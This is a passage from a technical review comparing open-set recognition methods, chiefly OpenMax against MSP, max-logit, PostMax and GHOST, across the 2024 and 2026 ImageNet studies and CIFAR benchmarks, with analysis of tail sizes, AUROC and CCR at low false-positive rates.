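| With negatives | Random noise | 0.751 | 0.734 | 0.784 |
| With negatives | Outdoor scenes | 0.746 | 0.672 | 0.765 |
| With negatives | Other 500 ImageNet classes | 0.717 | 0.737 | 0.739 |

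OpenMax and maximum softmax probability (MSP) perform practically identically when the classifier is trained in the ordinary way. When it is trained with negative examples, OpenMax does better than MSP on the other ImageNet classes but much worse on outdoor scenes.

Every method was tuned on random noise, to avoid favouring the photographs in the test, but this probably did little for OpenMax. Noise is easy to reject, and plain MSP already scores 0.786 on it, about as high as the classifier's accuracy allows. Nearly any OpenMax setting would therefore do well in tuning, including one that hardly changes the logits, and such a setting would produce this sort of tie.

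The study's scoring rule may also have lowered OpenMax's results, because it gives a score of zero to every image for which "unknown" ranks first, so those images all tie. For a third training method, the published results list the same six scores for outdoor scenes as for the other ImageNet classes, which looks like a copying error. The study is useful history, from a time when few people had tried these methods on hundreds of classes, but it doesn't show how well a well-tuned OpenMax performs. It also has no max-logit baseline.

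### Why the largest logit can beat the largest probability

Suppose an image from a known class gets logits of 12, 10 and 2, and an image from an unknown class gets 4, 1 and 0.

| | Known image | Unknown image |
|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 12 | 4 |
| Largest probability | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Max-logit ranks the known image higher, and MSP ranks the unknown one higher. The known image activates the network strongly but resembles two classes, so its probability is split. The unknown image activates the network weakly, yet one class is clearly ahead of the others. The logarithm of the largest probability shows what softmax does to the logits:

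log p_max = z_max − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

When one class dominates, the sum on the right is almost equal to the largest logit, and the two nearly cancel. MSP keeps some information about the feature vector's length, because a longer vector also widens the gaps between logits.

Minimizing the training loss encourages long feature vectors for familiar images. In a simplified case with two classes, let r be the length of the feature vector and m the correct class's lead over the other class per unit of length. The loss is then log(1 + exp(−rm)). If the network classifies the image correctly and m = 1, lengthening the vector from 1 to 5 cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.007. If it is wrong and m = −1, the same change raises the loss from 1.3 to 5.0. Training therefore lengthens the vectors of images that the network classifies correctly and shortens those of images it gets wrong.

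Vaze and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, with six known and four unknown classes. The feature vectors of all test images had similar lengths at the start of training, but those of known classes lengthened much more during training than those of unknown classes. Length alone, without any logits, worked well as a rejection score.

The loss explains why difficult training images have short vectors, but extending this explanation to unknown images assumes that the network treats them like difficult images. The assumption held in this test, but the PostMax team's measurements suggest that it may fail on large-scale data.

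Roady and colleagues saw something similar in a network with only two features, so each image can be plotted as a point. They trained the network on digits and then showed it pictures of clothing. Most of these landed near the origin, and few landed in the distant regions that MSP accepts and OpenMax rejects. Bendale and Boult proved that OpenMax limits open space risk, but that property would have prevented few mistakes here. OpenMax might still reject images near the origin if they are far enough from the class means, but a threshold on the length of the feature vector might reject them too.

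ODIN may have succeeded in their ImageNet test for a related reason. They found that much of its benefit comes from temperature scaling alone. At a very high temperature, softmax ranks images almost exactly by the largest logit minus the average logit, so it recovers some of the information that ordinary softmax discards.

In the second row of the TinyImageNet table, replacing MSP with max-logit raised AUROC but lowered the area under the CCR–FPR curve from 51.4 to 50.7. MSP gives a low score when two known classes have similarly high logits, and the classifier often mislabels these images. Max-logit accepts more of them. AUROC doesn't count the mistakes because it ignores labels, which is why Bisgin and colleagues reject it.

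### How much logit size helps at scale

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), two of whom also worked on the 2022 paper, returned to the question in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, which appeared in a journal in 2025. They compared MSP with scores that depend on the size of the logits, including max-logit and the energy score. They mention OpenMax in their review of earlier work but don't test it, so the study bears only on which simple baseline OpenMax should have to beat.

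These are their AUROC scores for networks with ordinary training, in percent, averaged over five runs:

| Images to detect | MSP | Max-logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six other datasets, CIFAR-10 known | 93.41 | 94.38 | 94.53 |
| Unknown classes, four small benchmarks | 88.90 | 90.32 | 90.34 |
| Dissimilar unknown classes, ImageNet | 80.16 | 80.28 | 79.76 |
| Similar unknown classes, ImageNet | 75.01 | 75.05 | 74.96 |
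| Corrupted images of known ImageNet classes | 64.63 | 67.92 | 68.05 |
| Artistic versions of known ImageNet classes | 80.53 | 86.71 | 87.04 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that scores sensitive to logit size are consistently the best. This overstates their advantage for open-set recognition on ImageNet, where max-logit leads MSP by about a tenth of a point or less. Max-logit's large leads at that scale are in the last two rows, which contain blurred photographs, drawings and similar images of classes the network was trained on. An open-set system should ideally accept a drawing of a dog as a dog, so sensitivity to such images may even be a fault.

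They also devised a measure that gives credit for accepting images the classifier labels correctly and for rejecting those it would mislabel. MSP scored slightly higher than max-logit on this measure when averaged over thresholds (0.661 versus 0.658).

The same study weakens the link between accuracy and rejection. These results are for ResNet-18 networks with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, and max-logit as the score:

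| Training | Accuracy on known classes | Average AUROC, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, 100 epochs | 92.27 | 85.1 |
| Ordinary loss, longer schedule | 95.45 | 94.38 |
| Ordinary loss with Mixup | 95.81 | 86.57 |
| ARPL with generated examples, 100 epochs | 92.99 | 90.18 |
| ARPL with generated examples, longer schedule | 91.02 | 95.05 |

The first two rows fit the rule. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, then raised accuracy slightly but lowered AUROC by almost 8 points. For ARPL, the less accurate network was about 5 points better at rejection.

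Mixup did not cause this harm on the four small benchmarks of unknown classes, where max-logit's average rose from 90.32 to 90.65. The accuracy link therefore looks more reliable for new classes from the same dataset than for images from other datasets. Wang and colleagues suspect that Mixup lowers the largest logits by training the network to split its confidence between two classes. That would hurt max-logit in particular. With Mixup, MSP did outperform max-logit on the six other datasets, by 87.82 to 86.57.

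## The 2024 ImageNet study that tuned every method

In 2024, Bisgin and colleagues compared simple thresholds with a tuned OpenMax, which neither Vaze and colleagues nor OpenOOD had clearly done. They applied MSP, max-logit and OpenMax to the same networks, trained on up to 151 ImageNet classes, and searched 96 OpenMax settings for each network.

The study also tested the Extreme Value Machine, which fits Weibull distributions to distances between classes, and a method by Zhou and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues' method took so long to train that the study varied only one of its settings, so the tuning wasn't equally thorough for every method.

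### From distant unknowns to similar ones

Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022) designed the three test protocols in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*. They divided ImageNet's classes using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific.

| Protocol | Known classes | Negative classes | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 dogs | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 non-animals, such as vehicles, food and devices |
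| P2 | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals |
| P3 | 151 mixed animals, plants and objects | 97 from the same mix | 164 from a similar mix |

P1 makes classification hard, because the network must tell 116 dog classes apart, but should make rejection easy. P3 is meant to make classification easy and rejection hard. For example, the goldfinch is a known class, the house finch is a negative class and the brambling is an unknown class. P2 is supposed to fall in between.

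These descriptions only approximate the class lists. P2's 55 "other" animals include eight toy dogs, such as the Chihuahua. P3's unknown classes include more than two dozen reptiles, although its known classes contain no turtles or lizards. With ordinary training, MSP has an AUROC of 77.3% on P2's unknown classes and 80.1% on P3's, so P2 is harder by that measure.

For each protocol, Bisgin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 120 epochs with three different losses:

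- **Plain softmax** uses only the known classes.
- **Garbage class** adds an output for the negative classes. Because there are so many negative images, the loss gives each one less weight. On P1, a negative image counts about one seventieth as much as an image of a dog.
- **Entropic open-set loss (EOS)**, which Dhamija and colleagues introduced, trains the network to spread its probability evenly when it sees a negative image. On P1, the target for a photograph of a zebra is 0.9% for each of the 116 dogs. Negative images keep their full weight.

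This makes nine networks, one for each combination of protocol and loss. The study reports no repeated training runs, so it can't show how much the results would vary between runs.

### A tail as large as the class

The OpenMax grid had six tail sizes (10, 100, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000), four values of the distance multiplier κ (1.5, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.3) and four values of α, the number of revised ranks (2, 3, 5 and 10). To compare settings, Bisgin and colleagues added up the CCR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% on validation images of known and negative classes. The last of these is just the accuracy on known classes. These settings had the highest sums:

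| Protocol | Training | Tail size | κ | α | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Plain softmax | 1,000 | 2.0 | 10 | 1.58 |
| P1 | Garbage class | 1,000 | 1.5 | 5 | 1.61 |
| P1 | EOS | 500 | 2.0 | 10 | 2.29 |
| P2 | Plain softmax | 1,000 | 2.3 | 10 | 1.17 |
| P2 | Garbage class | 750 | 1.7 | 5 | 1.26 |
| P2 | EOS | 500 | 2.0 | 3 | 1.62 |
| P3 | Plain softmax | 750 | 2.3 | 5 | 1.22 |
| P3 | Garbage class | 1,000 | 2.3 | 2 | 1.51 |
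| P3 | EOS | 250 | 2.0 | 10 | 1.92 |

Four of the nine tail sizes are 1,000, the largest in the grid. For plain softmax on P2, κ and α are also at their maximum, so a better setting may lie outside the grid.

A tail of 1,000 includes all or nearly all of the distances in every class, not just the largest ones. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class, and the protocols keep 80% of them for training, which leaves about 1,040. Even if the network classified all of those correctly, a tail of 1,000 would include 96% of them. The average class is smaller, with 1,002 training images on P1 and 963 on P2, and OpenMax can't use the images that the network misclassifies. Even the smallest tail selected in the search, 250, covers at least 24% of a class.

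Extreme value theory no longer applies when the tail includes most of the class, but the fit can still describe how far the class spreads. If κ stretches only the training distances, then with a tail of 1,000 and a κ of 2, the outlier probability F reaches 0.63 at about twice the distance that contains 63% of the class's training images. The study doesn't test whether a simple table of percentiles or a plain distance threshold would work as well.

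### How the search can jump

If no threshold reaches one of the low FPRs, the term for that FPR is zero in the selection sum. A setting that reaches a stricter FPR can therefore score much higher than one that doesn't, even if it does slightly worse at every other FPR.

For the garbage-class network on P3, the winning setting has α = 2 and a sum of 1.51. Raising α to 3 improves the CCR at an FPR of 10% from 50.8% to 51.2% and accuracy from 76.6% to 77.1%, but it lowers the sum to 1.28 because no threshold gets the FPR down to 1%.

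Rounding is the usual reason an FPR can't be reached. In 32-bit arithmetic, a softmax probability becomes exactly 1 when the top logit leads by about 17. On P3, with plain softmax training, more than 1% of the unknown test images get the maximum MSP score. Computing the log-odds of the top class directly from the logits would rank the images in the same order without most of these ties. The blanks in the results are therefore partly due to how the software stores scores, which makes them weaker evidence of how well the score separates images.

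### Where tail size matters

The appendix gives results for all 96 settings on each network. With κ = 2.3, α = 5 and plain softmax training, increasing the tail from 10 to 1,000 has these effects on the CCR for the validation images:

| | Tail 10 | Tail 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| P1, FPR 1% | 19.1% | 23.8% |
| P1, FPR 10% | 42.3% | 46.9% |
| P2, FPR 1% | 10.7% | 12.5% |
| P2, FPR 10% | 33.5% | 36.9% |
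| P3, FPR 10% | 43.8% | 44.3% |

Making the tail a hundred times larger adds almost 5 percentage points to the CCR at both FPRs on P1, but only half a point on P3. The effect on P1 is larger when OpenMax revises ten ranks (α = 10). With κ = 2.3, increasing the tail size from 100 to 1,000 then raises the CCR at an FPR of 10% from 42.4% to 51.6% and makes an FPR of 0.1% reachable.

With a tail size of 10, OpenMax has almost no effect. Its P1 validation figures in the table are close to MSP's 19.1% and 44.1% on test images of the same negative classes. Every κ in the grid increases the training distances by at least half, so with a small tail very few images lie far enough out to get a penalty.

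Tail size can still matter on P3, however. A lower κ and a higher α make OpenMax stricter, and with κ = 1.5 and α = 10, increasing the tail from 10 to 750 lowers the CCR at an FPR of 10% from 43.7% to 28.4%. On P1, the same change raises it from about 42% to 46.2%. A large tail can therefore greatly reduce the CCR on P3 but can hardly improve it, and the search selected a setting that has little effect.

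Bisgin and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely unknown images resemble known ones. OpenMax models only how far images of a class lie from one another, so it can catch distant unknowns but loses its advantage when unknowns look like known images. This is plausible for P1 and P3 but fits P2 less well. The validation images came from the negative classes, which in P2 are hunting dogs like the known classes, yet a larger tail still added 3.4 points there at an FPR of 10%. Perhaps the known classes matter as well, since those in P1 and P2 are all dogs, but three protocols are too few to separate these explanations.

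The best tail size also depends on how the network was trained. For the plain softmax network on P1, a tail of 1,000 with κ = 2 and α = 10 gives the highest sum in the grid. For the EOS network on P1, that setting scores 1.82, while a tail of 500 with the same κ and α scores 2.29.

Bisgin and colleagues conclude that OpenMax needs tuning for every new dataset, protocol or application. In 2026, van den Bergh and colleagues reused the protocols and chose settings by the area under the CCR–FPR curve. For ordinary training, this gave tail sizes of 750 on P1, 750 on P2 and 100 on P3. The change from 750 to 100 on P3 would be expected if many settings there score almost the same.

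### Results on unknown classes

These are the test results for plain softmax training, in percent. A dash means that no threshold reached that FPR.

| | AUROC | CCR at FPR 0.1% | CCR at FPR 1% | CCR at FPR 10% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, MSP | 88.1 | 7.7 | 31.9 | 55.0 | 67.8 |
| P1, max-logit | 96.9 | 14.2 | 50.3 | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| P1, OpenMax | 92.0 | 27.9 | 55.4 | 61.6 | 69.0 |
| P2, MSP | 77.3 | – | 18.9 | 44.0 | 68.3 |
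| P2, max-logit | 85.2 | 4.3 | 28.0 | 50.1 | 68.3 |
| P2, OpenMax | 75.9 | 8.3 | 17.3 | 41.6 | 68.8 |
| P3, MSP | 80.1 | – | – | 54.0 | 77.7 |
| P3, max-logit | 83.6 | 8.4 | 21.1 | 51.9 | 77.7 |
| P3, OpenMax | 81.0 | – | – | 54.6 | 77.4 |

At an FPR of 0.1% on P1, OpenMax accepts and correctly labels almost twice as many known images as max-logit and more than three times as many as MSP. At an FPR of 10%, max-logit is ahead by 4 points. OpenMax also changes some labels, which raises accuracy on known classes by 1.1 points (66 of the 5,800 test images), but this is too small to explain its lead at strict thresholds.

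An FPR of 0.1% on P1 means accepting only eight of 8,300 unknown images. A count that small would typically vary by about three between samples of test images, and moving that far along either method's curve would change its CCR by roughly 5 points, which is less than OpenMax's 14-point lead. OpenMax also beats max-logit at the same FPR on the other two P1 networks, by 31.1% to 2.3% with a garbage class and by 36.2% to 21.1% with EOS. These results are not fully independent confirmations, because all three networks are evaluated on the same test set with the same eight-image limit.

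P1's unknowns also include muzzles, which are classed as "devices", and many photographs of muzzles presumably show a dog wearing one. If a classifier accepts a sixth of the 50 muzzle images in the test set as dogs, those images alone bring its FPR to 0.1%, although most people would say the classifier was right.

The P2 results support OpenMax much less. It leads only at an FPR of 0.1%, which on P2 is two or three images. At 1% and 10% it does worse than MSP, even with the settings that did best on the validation images. On P3, OpenMax and MSP perform nearly the same, which is consistent with the flat grid results.

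For similar unknowns, Bisgin and colleagues conclude that none of the methods offers a reasonable improvement over MSP, and that max-logit makes matters worse. Max-logit does trail MSP by 2 points on P3 at an FPR of 10%, but it also reaches the two stricter FPRs, which MSP doesn't. Applying the study's selection sum to the test results puts max-logit first on both P2 (1.51, compared with 1.36 for OpenMax and 1.31 for MSP) and P3 (1.59, compared with 1.32 for both OpenMax and MSP). OpenMax ranks first only on P1, with 2.14 to max-logit's 1.98. Some of max-logit's advantage on P3 may come from avoiding the rounding problem.

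### MSP on a network that stopped early

OpenMax's best result looks less impressive next to an earlier result for the same protocol. Palechor and colleagues trained the same kind of network and tried stopping at the final epoch, as the 2024 study did, and at the epoch with the best confidence score on validation images. This score is higher when the network gives high probabilities for the right class and low ones for negative images. For plain softmax on P1, the best score came at epoch 20.

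| P1, unknown classes | CCR at FPR 0.1% | CCR at FPR 1% | CCR at FPR 10% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, 120 epochs | 7.7% | 31.9% | 55.0% | 67.8% |
| OpenMax, 120 epochs | 27.9% | 55.4% | 61.6% | 69.0% |
| MSP, 20 epochs | 27.0% | 54.3% | 66.4% | 66.7% |

With early stopping, MSP comes within about a point of tuned OpenMax at the two strict FPRs and is almost 5 points ahead at 10% FPR. Its accuracy is 1.1 points lower than that of MSP on the final network. Comparing results across the two papers is reasonable here because their MSP figures at 120 epochs almost match.

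The likely reason is overconfidence. Calculated from the published confidence scores, the average top probability for an unknown image rose from 0.10 after 20 epochs to 0.54 after 120. The extra training made the network slightly better at telling dogs apart but much more confident when it labelled a vehicle as a dog. This is a clear exception to Vaze and colleagues' rule that more accurate classifiers reject unknown classes better.

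Negative images were used to choose both the stopping epoch and OpenMax's settings, so this comparison comes closer to tuning the methods with equal care than any in the main results. It suggests that much of OpenMax's gain on P1 came from correcting an overconfident network. OpenMax might also improve on the 20-epoch network, but neither study tested that combination.

Early stopping doesn't always help. On P2, it lowered MSP's CCR from 18.9% to 13.4% at an FPR of 1%, and from 44.3% to 38.4% at 10%. On P3, it made FPRs of 0.1% and 1% reachable, with CCRs of 8.3% and 23.9%, but lowered the CCR at 10% from 54.0% to 50.9%. Bisgin and colleagues didn't use early stopping because they knew of no validation measure that suited every loss. This kept the training consistent, but it meant that the main baseline used a network with unusually poor probabilities.

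### The dispute over AUROC

Max-logit has the highest AUROC on all three protocols, for both negative and unknown classes, when each score uses its best training loss. But another method often has a higher CCR at a chosen FPR. Bisgin and colleagues therefore call it misleading to treat the AUROC results alone as support for Vaze and colleagues' claim that max-logit on a good classifier is enough.

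AUROC ignores labels and also averages over all thresholds, while a deployed system has to use one. In many applications, especially where a person must check every false alarm, the useful thresholds are those with very few false positives.

Averaging over thresholds explains the disagreement on P1. FPRs below 1% cover only one hundredth of the horizontal axis, so they can contribute at most 1 percentage point to AUROC. OpenMax could be far better at these FPRs and still have a lower AUROC, as it does by 4.9 points. Reporting the share of known images accepted at a low FPR would also ignore labels, but it would show OpenMax's strength at strict thresholds if that strength is as large as the CCR suggests. Averaging over thresholds and ignoring labels are therefore separate objections to AUROC.

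Palechor and colleagues also reject macro-F1, the average of the F-measures for each class. They object that it can use a different threshold for each class, often chosen on the test set, and that it treats "unknown" as another class. Accepting a toaster as a dog then counts as the same kind of mistake as confusing two breeds, although the consequences may be different.

CCR at a low FPR can depend on a handful of images, and rounding can leave it undefined. The ranking of methods also changes with the FPR. On P1, OpenMax is preferable to max-logit on these networks at an FPR of 1%, but max-logit is preferable at 10%. AUROC doesn't show which method is better at a given FPR, but it helps to show whether a scoring rule separates known from unknown images at all. Van den Bergh and colleagues report it for that reason, alongside measures that take labels into account.

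### Tuning needs examples of what to reject

Even the "plain softmax" results for OpenMax depend on negative classes. The network was not trained on these classes, but the grid search used them to choose the tail size, κ and α. MSP and max-logit were not tuned on them.

The search also seems to have tuned OpenMax to the wrong kind of image on P1, where the negative classes are animals and the unknown classes are not. On test images from the negative classes, OpenMax beats max-logit by 54.3% to 50.5% at an FPR of 10%, and has a slightly higher AUROC. On the unknown classes, max-logit does better on both measures. Tuning may not be the only cause, since vehicles and food might also produce unusually small logits, which would help max-logit.

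Someone deploying a classifier may have no suitable negative images for choosing a tail size, and accuracy on known classes is a poor substitute. On P1, with κ = 2.3 and α = 5, increasing the tail size from 10 to 1,000 changes validation accuracy by less than a point. With the κ values in this grid, a small tail like Bendale and Boult's would be safe, but mostly because it leaves OpenMax close to MSP.

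Bisgin and colleagues suggest that fitting the Weibull distributions to held-out images of the known classes, instead of the training images, might make κ unnecessary. This change would need no negative images, but they left testing it for future work.

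## The 2026 study that separated training from scoring

OpenMax's best results in 2024 came from an overconfident network, so it might have had less to correct in a better-trained one. Van den Bergh and colleagues provide evidence on this in a paper for the British Machine Vision Conference of November 2026. They trained new networks on the same three ImageNet protocols, tuned OpenMax again for each network, and compared it with four other scores. They mainly asked whether the best score depends on how the network was trained.

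### Five ways to train, five ways to score

Two of the five training methods use only the known classes. One is ordinary cross-entropy training, and the other is ARPL, which Vaze and colleagues also tested. The other three also use negative classes:

- **Garbage class** adds one output for all the negative images.
- **Outlier exposure** is almost the same as the entropic open-set loss (EOS) in the 2024 study, but gives negative images half the weight.
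- **Objectosphere** adds a term to EOS that pushes the feature vectors of negative images toward zero length and those of known images above a minimum length.

The five scores are MSP, max-logit, OpenMax and the newer PostMax and GHOST. PostMax divides the largest logit by the length of the feature vector. GHOST, which Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) introduced, divides the largest logit by a measure of how unusual the features are for the predicted class and has no settings to tune. Manuel Günther, who worked on the 2026 study, also helped to develop PostMax and GHOST, so he has some stake in the results.

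Van den Bergh and colleagues ran the small-scale tests on CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, adding as many negative classes as unknown ones, and repeated each test on five random selections of classes. For ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch so that the unknown classes could not have appeared in any earlier training. They ran each training method only once on ImageNet.

The OpenMax search covered 140 settings: seven tail sizes from 10 to 1,000, four values of the multiplier κ and five values of α, the number of revised ranks. The team repeated the search for every network and kept the setting with the largest area under the CCR–FPR curve on validation images. As in 2024, the search used negative classes to tune OpenMax even when the network had been trained without them.

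To separate the effect of a score from that of training, van den Bergh and colleagues define the contribution of a postprocessor g on a trained network f as its gain over MSP on that network:

Δ(g | f) = M(g, f) − M(MSP, f)

M can be any of the measures. For example, if MSP has an AUROC of 95.3% and OpenMax has 98.7% on the same network, OpenMax contributes 3.4 points. If a better network raises both AUROCs equally, the contribution stays the same.

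### Results with ordinary training

These are the AUROC scores after cross-entropy training, in percent, with standard deviations over the five selections of classes for CIFAR:

| | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.7 ± 0.8 | 91.6 ± 0.6 | 95.3 | 80.1 | 86.4 |
| OpenMax | 94.5 ± 0.5 | 92.7 ± 0.5 | 98.7 | 83.4 | 86.4 |
| Max-logit | 96.6 ± 0.5 | 94.5 ± 0.4 | 98.5 | 87.8 | 87.7 |
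| PostMax | 94.7 ± 0.3 | 92.3 ± 0.4 | 98.0 | 88.2 | 88.7 |
| GHOST | 95.1 ± 0.3 | 91.8 ± 0.4 | 99.1 | 88.9 | 88.6 |

OpenMax beats MSP on every benchmark except P3, where they tie. It beats max-logit only on P1, by 0.2 points, a gap that could easily disappear with a second training run. On the other four benchmarks, max-logit leads OpenMax by 1.3 to 4.4 points without any tuning.

Boult, who co-invented OpenMax, and his colleagues wrote in *COSTARR* (2025) that OpenMax had not done much better in experiments than a good closed-set classifier. The 2026 study's results are slightly more favorable. A tuned OpenMax can improve somewhat on a good classifier that uses MSP, but switching to max-logit usually helps more.

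The networks are much better than those of Bisgin and colleagues. On P1, accuracy on known classes rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, and MSP's AUROC rose from 88.1% to 95.3%. OpenMax's contribution hardly changed on P1 (from 3.9 points to 3.4), so better training improved MSP and OpenMax by similar amounts. On P2, it rose from −1.4 points to 3.3, so the 2024 result on P2 was not a reliable guide to how OpenMax would do on another network.

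The next table gives CCR at three FPRs, accuracy on known classes and the area under the CCR–FPR curve, all in percent. A dash means no threshold reached that FPR.

| | CCR at FPR 0.1% | CCR at FPR 1% | CCR at FPR 10% | Accuracy | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, MSP | 22.7 | 53.4 | 71.8 | 77.4 | 75.6 |
| P1, OpenMax | 34.4 | 65.0 | 76.6 | 77.0 | 76.5 |
| P1, max-logit | 31.3 | 64.1 | 76.6 | 77.4 | 76.8 |
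| P1, PostMax | 33.0 | 65.9 | 75.9 | 77.4 | 76.7 |
| P1, GHOST | 44.9 | 71.4 | 77.0 | 77.4 | 77.1 |
| P2, MSP | – | 21.8 | 50.5 | 74.0 | 64.9 |
| P2, OpenMax | 3.6 | 24.5 | 51.5 | 73.7 | 66.3 |
| P2, max-logit | 8.4 | 25.0 | 58.9 | 74.0 | 68.5 |
| P2, PostMax | 7.4 | 30.5 | 59.9 | 74.0 | 68.8 |
| P2, GHOST | 10.3 | 30.3 | 61.3 | 74.0 | 69.1 |
| P3, MSP | – | 21.4 | 64.9 | 85.7 | 78.1 |
| P3, OpenMax | – | 20.9 | 64.6 | 85.3 | 77.9 |
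| P3, max-logit | 3.2 | 14.6 | 62.6 | 85.7 | 77.9 |
| P3, PostMax | 1.9 | 17.7 | 66.3 | 85.7 | 78.9 |
| P3, GHOST | 2.3 | 20.1 | 65.9 | 85.7 | 78.8 |

In 2024, OpenMax's strongest result was its 14-point lead over max-logit on P1 at an FPR of 0.1%. Here the lead is 3 points, and it could easily be due to chance, since that FPR allows only about eight unknown images. At an FPR of 1%, the lead shrank from 5 points to 1. OpenMax is still almost 12 points ahead of MSP at both FPRs, but that is about half its 2024 lead.

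### Where the measures disagree

On P1, OpenMax has a higher AUROC than max-logit but a smaller area under the CCR–FPR curve. OpenMax is the only one of the five scores that can change which known class ranks first, and these changes lower accuracy by 0.4 points, a loss that AUROC does not measure.

Max-logit has the opposite problem on P3. Its AUROC is 1.3 points above MSP's, but at an FPR of 1% it accepts and correctly labels only 14.6% of known images, compared with 21.4% for MSP. A small group of unknown images with very large logits could cause this, because it would raise the threshold without affecting AUROC much.

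The largest disagreement is on CIFAR+10, where GHOST has a slightly higher AUROC than OpenMax, but its CCR at an FPR of 1% is 28.1%, compared with 67.8% for OpenMax and 72.5% for max-logit. Choosing GHOST for its AUROC would have been a mistake here for anyone who needed a low false positive rate.

Bisgin and colleagues selected settings by the sum of four CCRs. If OpenMax, MSP and max-logit were ranked by the same sum, OpenMax would come first on P1, max-logit on P2 and MSP on P3.

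The CIFAR results at the lowest FPRs are less useful. MSP's average CCR on CIFAR+10 is 43.0% at an FPR of 0.01% but 40.5% at 0.1%, although allowing more false positives can never lower a single system's CCR. The averages probably leave out class selections for which no threshold reached the FPR. On CIFAR+50, MSP's CCR at an FPR of 0.01% has a standard deviation of zero, which suggests that it comes from only one selection.

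### Does a gain carry over to another network?

Van den Bergh and colleagues conclude that scores and training methods make almost perfectly independent contributions when the training uses only known classes. Their results support this for most scores but not for OpenMax. The table shows each score's contribution in points of area under the CCR–FPR curve:

| | P1, ordinary | P1, ARPL | P2, ordinary | P2, ARPL | P3, ordinary | P3, ARPL |
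|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | +0.9 | +0.4 | +1.4 | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Max-logit | +1.2 | +1.3 | +3.6 | +3.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| PostMax | +1.1 | +1.1 | +3.9 | +3.7 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| GHOST | +1.5 | +1.5 | +4.2 | +4.0 | +0.7 | +0.8 |

With ARPL, OpenMax loses more than half of its contribution on P1 and P2, whereas the other three scores keep most or all of theirs. This seems to be because OpenMax changes some of the classifier's labels. It raises AUROC by about 3 points on both protocols with either training method, but on the ARPL networks its label changes lower accuracy by 0.9 points on P1 and 1.6 on P2. Using OpenMax only to decide whether to reject an image, and keeping the classifier's original label, would avoid this loss, but the study didn't test that.

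### How much the chosen tail size moves

These are the settings that the search selected for ordinary training on the five CIFAR selections:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR+10, tail size | 100 | 100 | 250 | 10 | 100 |
| CIFAR+10, κ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR+10, α | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| CIFAR+50, tail size | 250 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR+50, κ | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
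| CIFAR+50, α | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

On CIFAR+10, the best tail size varies by a factor of 25, from about 0.2% to 5% of a class's 5,000 training images. Every column uses the same network design, training procedure and source datasets, so only the choice of classes and the randomness of training differ.

OpenMax's performance varies much less than its settings do. Its AUROC on CIFAR+10 has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, less than MSP's 0.8, so the search was probably choosing among settings that work about equally well. The largest tail on each benchmark also comes with the largest κ, which partly cancels the larger tail's effect. A "best" tail size is therefore not very informative without its κ.

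For the ImageNet networks with ordinary training, the search chose a tail of 750 on P1 and P2 and 100 on P3. A tail of 750 covers at least 72% of a class, while 100 covers roughly a tenth of a large one. Bisgin and colleagues had chosen 750 for P3, and the two studies differ in several ways that might explain this:

| | 2024 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam, learning rate 0.001 | Stochastic gradient descent with momentum, learning rate falling from 0.1 |
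| Network kept | After the last of 120 epochs | At the best validation confidence within 120 epochs |
| Design | ResNet-50 with an extra feature layer | ResNet-50 |
| Accuracy on P3 | 77.7% | 85.7% |
| OpenMax settings tried | 96 | 140, adding a tail of 50 and α = 1 |
| Selection measure | Sum of CCR at four FPRs | Area under the CCR–FPR curve |
| Choice for P3 (tail, κ, α) | 750, 2.3, 5 | 100, 2.0, 2 |

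Van den Bergh and colleagues used only known classes to measure the validation confidence of networks with ordinary training, because including negative images gave unreliable results.

Any of these differences could have changed which setting was chosen, since only small score differences separated the settings. In the 2024 search on P3, the winning setting had a sum of 1.2201, a setting with a tail of 100 reached 1.2172, and one with a tail of 10 reached 1.213. The switch from 750 to 100, though large, may have had almost no effect on the results. On P3 in 2026, the chosen OpenMax setting and MSP have the same AUROC to one decimal place.

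### Does ignoring vector length explain OpenMax's weakness?

Van den Bergh and colleagues divide the scores into those that use the length of the feature vector, which they call "magnitude", and those that don't. Max-logit, PostMax and GHOST belong to the first group, and all three usually do better on ImageNet. MSP and OpenMax belong to the second, OpenMax because the study's version measures cosine distance, which depends only on direction.

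This account fits the overall pattern, but vector length still affects OpenMax's final score through the logits. OpenMax also matches or slightly beats max-logit on P1, which is hard to explain if it lacks crucial information.

PostMax is an even more awkward case because it uses the feature vector's length mainly to cancel that length's effect, yet still beats OpenMax by almost 5 points of AUROC on P2. If the last layer has no bias term, as in the study's notation, each logit is the product of the feature vector's length, the class weight vector's length and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Dividing by the feature vector's length, as in the formula that *SmoothOperator* (2026) gives for PostMax, removes that length entirely. Van den Bergh and colleagues divide by the length plus 1 to avoid trouble with very short vectors, so increasing the length from 20 to 30 raises the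 score by less than 2%.

PostMax was also designed for unknown images that have longer feature vectors than known ones, but in the 2026 networks unknown images tended to have shorter ones. PostMax's good results must therefore have another cause, perhaps that it compares an image with the classifier's own weights instead of with a class mean, or that it doesn't change the label.

The study runs OpenMax only with cosine distance, whereas a direct test would run it with Euclidean distance on the same networks. The study also doesn't include a plain threshold on cosine distance, so it can't show whether the Weibull fit improves on using that distance alone.

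### Training with negative classes changes the ranking

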